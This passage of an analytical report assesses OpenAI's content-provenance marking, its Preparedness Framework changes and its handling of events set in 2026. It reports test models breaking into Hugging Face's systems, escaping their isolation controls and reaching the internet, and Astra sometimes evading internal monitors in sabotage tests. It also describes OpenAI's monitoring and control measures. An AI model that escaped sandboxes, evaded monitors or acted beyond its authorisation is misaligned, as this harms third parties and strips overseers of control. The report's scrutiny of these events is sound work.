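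OpenAI's terms were fairly typical for this kind of bounty. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak through a private program, also under a non-disclosure agreement. Google's program for AI flaws was open to almost anyone and let researchers decide when to publish, provided they gave notice, but it paid at most $20,000. xAI excluded model behaviour from its bounty.

### How a file can show where it came from

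OpenAI has used two main methods to mark images and audio. The first is C2PA, an open standard for provenance data that camera makers and news organisations also use. For an image, it works like this:

1. The image generator writes a short record of which tool made the file, when, and what was done to it.
2. It adds a digital fingerprint calculated from the image, which ties the record to that image.
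3. It signs the record with a secret cryptographic key belonging to OpenAI and stores the signed record in the file.
4. A website or checking tool uses OpenAI's public certificate to verify the signature, then recalculates the fingerprint. A mismatch shows that someone has changed the image or the record.

OpenAI's *Content provenance*, a guide for developers, includes a sample result that lists the company that signed the image, the model that made it and the time to the second. If a user edits the image in ChatGPT, OpenAI adds the edit to the record. In one of its examples, the record shows that a user added a Santa hat to a picture of a caterpillar.

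Although the signature makes the record hard to forge, the record is easily lost because it is stored in the file alongside the image. A program that re-saves the file, or a social media platform that processes an upload, may keep the image and drop the record. The image looks the same afterwards but no longer has a record to check.

A generator adds a hidden watermark by making changes to the picture or sound that are too small for people to notice but form a pattern a detector can recognise. Because the watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, it can survive some of the conversions that destroy a C2PA record, though heavy alteration may still erase it. It carries less information than a C2PA record, since a detector can find that an OpenAI tool probably processed the file but not what the tool did.

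### Images, video and voices

OpenAI added these marks gradually over about two and a half years.

| Content | Mark | In place |
|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 images | C2PA | from early 2024 |
| Voice Engine, a voice model in limited preview | audio watermark | by May 2024 |
| Sora videos | C2PA; visible watermarks also used | C2PA by February 2025 |
| Images from ChatGPT, the API and the coding agent Codex | C2PA and hidden watermark | both from May 2026 |
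| Audio from ChatGPT and the API | hidden watermark | from July 2026 |

OpenAI released DALL·E 3 to ChatGPT users in autumn 2023, months before it began attaching C2PA records to the images. The delay didn't break commitment 5, which covers only systems introduced after a company has developed its marking system. The commitment sets no deadline for developing one, so the longer a company takes, the more of its systems can be exempt.

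It is unclear whether C2PA alone was "robust", as the commitment requires. In a case study for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, OpenAI (2024) wrote that even unsophisticated people could easily evade the metadata methods of the time. It added that few browsers and platforms had adopted these methods, which limited their value to people viewing images online. Yet C2PA remained OpenAI's main way of marking still images for the next two years.

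OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced the remedy in May, which was to add SynthID, a hidden watermark developed by Google DeepMind, to images alongside the C2PA record. For images, OpenAI therefore kept the promise before May 2026 only if "robust" is read generously, and much more convincingly after that.

OpenAI can't force platforms to preserve its records, and commitment 5 doesn't make it responsible for what they do. OpenAI promised to work with others on shared standards, and it has. It joined C2PA's steering committee in May 2024, and in 2026 it obtained formal recognition that its tools follow C2PA's standard, so that other companies' software can trust and pass on its records. But OpenAI warns users that platforms may remove the records. In its accounts, it explains how marks get lost but doesn't give the share that survive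 on any platform.

OpenAI's record on audio is weaker. The commitment covers publicly available systems, but the only example of marked audio in OpenAI's February 2025 progress report came from Voice Engine, which the general public couldn't use. OpenAI didn't announce watermarks for audio from ChatGPT and the API until 31 July 2026.

OpenAI has a possible defence, because the commitment exempts content that people can readily recognise as AI-made, "such as the default voices of AI assistants". That plausibly covers ChatGPT talking to its own user. It less plausibly covers a recording made through the API and played to someone who doesn't know its source. Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on which audio systems were in scope and whether their output carried some other mark before July 2026.

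### Who could check a suspicious image?

Commitment 5 also requires companies to develop tools to determine whether their own system made a file. OpenAI announced one for DALL·E 3 in October 2023. It was a classifier, an AI model that assesses an image by its appearance and doesn't need a mark. OpenAI held it back at first, partly because it feared people would trust the results too much. The company had withdrawn a similar tool for text in July 2023 after complaints about low accuracy.

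In May 2024, research labs and research-oriented journalism nonprofits could apply to test the image classifier. OpenAI reported in *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024) that, in internal tests, an early version identified about 98% of DALL·E 3 images and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made by AI. It was less accurate at distinguishing DALL·E 3 images from those made by other companies' models, wrongly flagging 5–10% of the latter.

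Everyone else had to wait until May 2026 for OpenAI's public checking page, nearly three years after the promise. Before then, they could use other software to read a file's C2PA record if it still had one. The commitment calls for a tool but doesn't require public access, so the restricted classifier met that part of the commitment. But it did little to advance the stated aim of helping "users" understand what is AI-generated.

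By November 2026, anyone could upload an image, audio file or PDF to the page, and developers could run the same checks through the API. According to OpenAI's help page, the API's coverage excludes a few older models that OpenAI is about to retire, including gpt-image-1 and sora-2, and coverage of OpenAI models sold through Microsoft's Azure cloud service varies. OpenAI has discontinued the Sora product. If the checker finds no signal, the file may still have come from OpenAI, because it may predate the marks or have lost them.

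### The watermark OpenAI kept back

OpenAI had also built a watermark for text but chose not to release it. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that working versions had existed for some time. According to The Decoder's account of the story, the watermark was reportedly 99.9% effective when there was enough text to examine.

In April 2023, an OpenAI survey found that people worldwide supported a tool for detecting AI by four to one. But nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival didn't, according to a Journal passage quoted in *4th August 2024* (Willison, 2024). Willison, a software developer, concluded that watermarking would put a company at a disadvantage without stopping determined cheats, who could switch to another model.

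OpenAI gave other reasons, saying that people could defeat the watermark by rewording a passage with another AI model, and that detection might stigmatise people who use ChatGPT to write in a second language. These are serious objections, although the survey suggests the company had a commercial reason to accept them.

Whatever its motives, withholding the text watermark didn't break commitment 5, which applies only to audio and visual content.

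OpenAI eventually began watermarking text because of a law. In August 2026, Anthropic introduced a text watermark designed to meet the EU AI Act, while OpenAI's efforts still focused mainly on images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026). OpenAI followed in October with textGrain, which slightly changes the model's odds of choosing particular words, using a secret pattern that a detector can look for.

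In tests across the EU's 24 official languages, the detector caught between 42.2% (Romanian) and 69.0% (Spanish) of watermarked text samples when set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. OpenAI later strengthened the watermark for the weaker languages. ChatGPT applies the watermark only in the EU, but API customers anywhere can turn it on. Only approved research and academic institutions can use the detector.

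## Did OpenAI set and keep the risk limits it promised at Seoul?

OpenAI did not need to produce anything new to meet the Seoul deadline of February 2025 because it already had its Preparedness Framework. In the first version, OpenAI (2023) described the framework as another way to meet the White House commitments.

Before signing the Seoul commitments in May 2024, OpenAI could have loosened or dropped the framework without owing governments an explanation. By signing, it promised to stay within published limits on severe risk and to give public reasons for changing its approach. It changed its approach in April 2025, two months after the deadline.

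### From risk scores to capability thresholds

Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI graded each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four areas, once without safety measures and once with them. OpenAI could release a model only if its grade with safety measures was "medium" or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was "high" or below.

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), assesses a model's capabilities separately from OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI first tests a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests, to see whether it has reached High or Critical capability. If it has, OpenAI decides whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

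| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Risk after safety measures must be "medium" or below | A High or Critical model needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| Further development | Risk after safety measures must be "high" or below | At Critical, halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, then apply them during development |
| Areas tracked | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
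| Testing during development | Includes a test whenever effective computing power more than doubles | At a checkpoint OpenAI chooses, if its forecasts justify one |

OpenAI said it removed the "low" and "medium" levels because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. That is an odd description of "medium", which had been the highest score a model could have and still go on sale. OpenAI could fairly answer that the line between medium and high was the one that mattered, and that the new High threshold serves the same purpose.

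The new rule requires OpenAI to halt development as soon as a model has Critical capability. This is stricter than the old rule, which let OpenAI continue if safety measures brought the score down to "high". But the new rule is looser about ending a halt. OpenAI can do so by specifying safeguards and judging them sufficient, whereas the old rule required it to grade the model again with the safety measures in place.

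OpenAI also made the Critical level for hacking easier to reach. In the 2023 version, one way a model could reach it was by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version requires this only in "many hardened real-world critical systems". Under the old wording, OpenAI could more easily have argued that GPT-6 Astra was below the Critical level.

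### Are OpenAI's reasons good enough?

OpenAI published the changes and its reasons, as the Seoul commitments required. It attached a change log to the new framework. In a separate post, it called the framework a "living document" and described new reports on safeguards that would guide release decisions.

OpenAI's weakest justification is for its decision to stop tracking persuasion. It said that persuasion's risks didn't fit the definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle them through its usage rules and misuse investigations. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing and pointed to OpenAI's earlier definition of critical persuasion as the power to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. In 2023, OpenAI had called such a model "a powerful weapon for controlling nation-states",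 and it's hard to see how a weapon of that kind could fail to cause severe harm.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026 partly restores persuasion as a covered risk by listing harmful manipulation. But OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, and the 2025 version of that framework still omits persuasion.

OpenAI didn't break the Seoul commitments by dropping persuasion from the risks it covers, because the commitments let each company decide which severe risks to cover. A company must give reasons for its choices, but the commitments set no standard for how good those reasons must be.

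### If a rival releases something dangerous

The 2025 framework also lets OpenAI lower its own requirements in a risk area if another developer releases a High or Critical system in that area without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and decide that lowering the requirements wouldn't meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's and share information to back that up.

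The Seoul commitments concern the risk from a company's own models and have no exception for what rivals do. OpenAI's clause allows one, on the argument that its restraint achieves less once people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. If OpenAI used the clause to release a model whose risk exceeded its original limit, it would be relying on its freedom to revise the limit rather than keeping to it.

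OpenAI didn't cite the clause when it released Astra. But the framework also lists rivals' releases among the things OpenAI considers in every ordinary decision about whether safeguards are sufficient. That provision doesn't itself require OpenAI to tell the public, so outsiders might not learn how much weight OpenAI gave to a rival's behaviour.

### What reviewers made of the framework

In February 2025, the Midas Project's Seoul Tracker compared the sixteen signatories' policies with the components of the Seoul text. It found that ten companies missed at least one component and gave none of them a grade above B-. It called the thresholds in OpenAI's 2023 framework vague, and OpenAI itself had called them "speculative" in that document.

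The revision only partly fixed this. OpenAI now gives five criteria for choosing which risks to track, including that a risk must be measurable and new compared with what existing tools allow. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the new version, still found the High threshold for hacking vague. It objected that the threshold depends on a model automating attacks, when a model could give human hackers an alarming boost well before that. It also said the framework was very unclear about how much assurance OpenAI would need that its misuse safeguards worked.

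Coggins and colleagues went further in 2025 by examining what the wording obliges OpenAI to do. They concluded, as their title states, that *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. This is fair about particular practices, because OpenAI lists examples of safeguards but warns readers not to treat them as a definitive checklist. The framework does contain a general duty, since a model with High capability "must have" sufficient safeguards before release, but its weakness is that OpenAI decides what is sufficient.

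In its July 2026 index, published before the hardest test of OpenAI's framework, the Future of Life Institute listed OpenAI's implementation of the framework as "in progress" and said that leading companies had weakened their pledges to pause. For OpenAI, the criticism about pausing applies more to how a pause ends than to how it begins.

### The summer of 2026

OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability in an internal evaluation, with some of their usual refusals reduced. It later found that a group of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, had broken into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had told the models to target Hugging Face, and they had also got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised part of OpenAI's own research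 infrastructure.

OpenAI's containment failed with a model it already rated High, but the damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so the incident doesn't show that OpenAI exceeded its risk limit. OpenAI had warned in its framework that a model able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could undermine its control of every other risk. But the framework required High-standard safeguards against a misbehaving model only for "large-scale internal deployment", and it's unclear from public evidence whether these tests qualified.

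OpenAI said its production safeguards would probably have prevented the attack if they had been running. That is somewhat reassuring about the products it sells, but not about its research, where it had removed protections to see what its models could do.

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements and extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily (*OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026).

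Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, suggested that the slowdown might be the first by a leading AI company because of what its own model could do. But Constantin also noted that OpenAI's test agents had escaped their environments at least three times in three weeks. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said he was proud the company was "erring on the side of caution".

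On 18 August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It also admitted that it had not previously monitored every test and training run in which models used tools.

Under the new system, detectors examine a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and reasoning. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, which suggests that the company wasn't only trying to look careful.

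### Did OpenAI obey its own halt rule?

On 1 September, OpenAI gave Astra its first Critical rating in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of Critical models until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI never halted all work on Astra. After the two-week pause, it continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and on 28 August, four days before the rating, it restarted a large training run that it had put on hold.

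The framework's wording gives OpenAI a reasonable defence. Until 1 September, OpenAI had said only that it couldn't rule out the Critical level. For models it only expects to reach that level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, and OpenAI added some. By the time it made the rating, it had already decided which safeguards it considered adequate, so the condition for ending the halt had been met.

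The defence works because OpenAI decides when to issue the rating and sets the standard for safeguards. There's no sign that it delayed the rating to avoid a halt, and it had warned the public within a day of first suspecting the problem. But OpenAI never had to stop anything because of the framework's strongest rule alone.

OpenAI appears not to have updated its framework when it said it expected to. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to make another update before any of its models reached Critical. In August 2026 it was still promising to revise the framework, and in September it rated and released Astra under the existing thresholds. This isn't a clear breach, because OpenAI had stated an expectation rather than made a promise, but it left the company without a published Critical standard for safeguards when it first needed one. The Seoul commitments ask companies to set out in advance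 what they will do when a model reaches a threshold, and OpenAI's plan was largely to stop and work out the details.

### Does a restricted release keep the risk below the limit?

OpenAI launched Astra on 3 September, first to a limited set of organisations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* said access would extend within days to paying ChatGPT users and developers. OpenAI kept the most advanced hacking functions for a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defenders later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that other users could get help with defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security flaws, but not with building exploits.

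Restricting a model in this way can satisfy the Seoul commitments, which limit the risk that remains after safeguards rather than the model's ability. A company may therefore release a Critical model if its safeguards work well enough.

OpenAI's tests suggested that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to help with hacking or attempt it. When given prompts designed to get past its safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face attack, which gave models very hard tasks and a chance to break into surrounding systems instead. Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to break in during 56% of runs, and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that can stop Astra in ordinary use when it seems to be acting without authorisation.

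The remaining risk is still hard to estimate. The refusal figure means that the model didn't refuse about one in twelve of those hostile requests, leaving OpenAI's other defences to catch them. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers asked it to carry out sabotage. After the launch, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures in its alignment tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

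Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own weaknesses. OpenAI said the launch safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately intended. It therefore plans to loosen them, so a judgement that the risk was low enough on 3 September doesn't show that it will stay low enough as access widens.

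A note to the Seoul commitments says it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but outsiders can test only the models' capabilities, not the risk OpenAI promised to limit. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The institute said this supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models. But it tested them with safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave them extra starting access. The result is strong evidence of what the models can do, but outsiders can infer little from it about the risk from the restricted product.

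OpenAI has not published a probability or other figure for how low that remaining risk must be for its safeguards to count as sufficient. It has explained why it thinks Astra is below the limit, and no public evidence shows that assessment is wrong. The public evidence is not enough to determine whether OpenAI kept this promise.

### Another pause

A month after OpenAI described new research controls meant to keep a single compromised job from reaching the internet, it had a further lapse. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that the company again paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, this time because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

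During the pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, a detailed, evidence-based argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI called that standard an aspiration and said it was still working on a framework to turn the practice into rules.

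By November, OpenAI was training frontier models without a live internet connection. The Japanese news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (2026) reported that a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet, and that OpenAI can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This isn't comparable with the 30 minutes that staff had in August, which were for deciding whether to stop a job, because the 35 seconds start after that decision.

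The pauses count in OpenAI's favour because it repeatedly gave up expensive research time when its controls failed. But the second pause suggests that OpenAI was too confident in those controls when it resumed large-scale training in August.

### Who decides?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews the evidence on a model and can recommend release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards inadequate. Under the framework, the group should keep any further demands as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

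Outsiders can inform this process but can't use it to block a release. The framework provides for independent testing of a model's capabilities when OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and such testing is "available and feasible". The advisory group can also choose to seek outside expert opinions.

This arrangement complies with the Seoul commitments, which leave the judgement to the company. Under it, employees and board members of the company selling Astra decide whether it is safe enough to sell. OpenAI now wants governments to play a larger part, and its proposals on democratic governance call for stronger public institutions to test models before release and for government measures to help keep the pace of development in line with safety.
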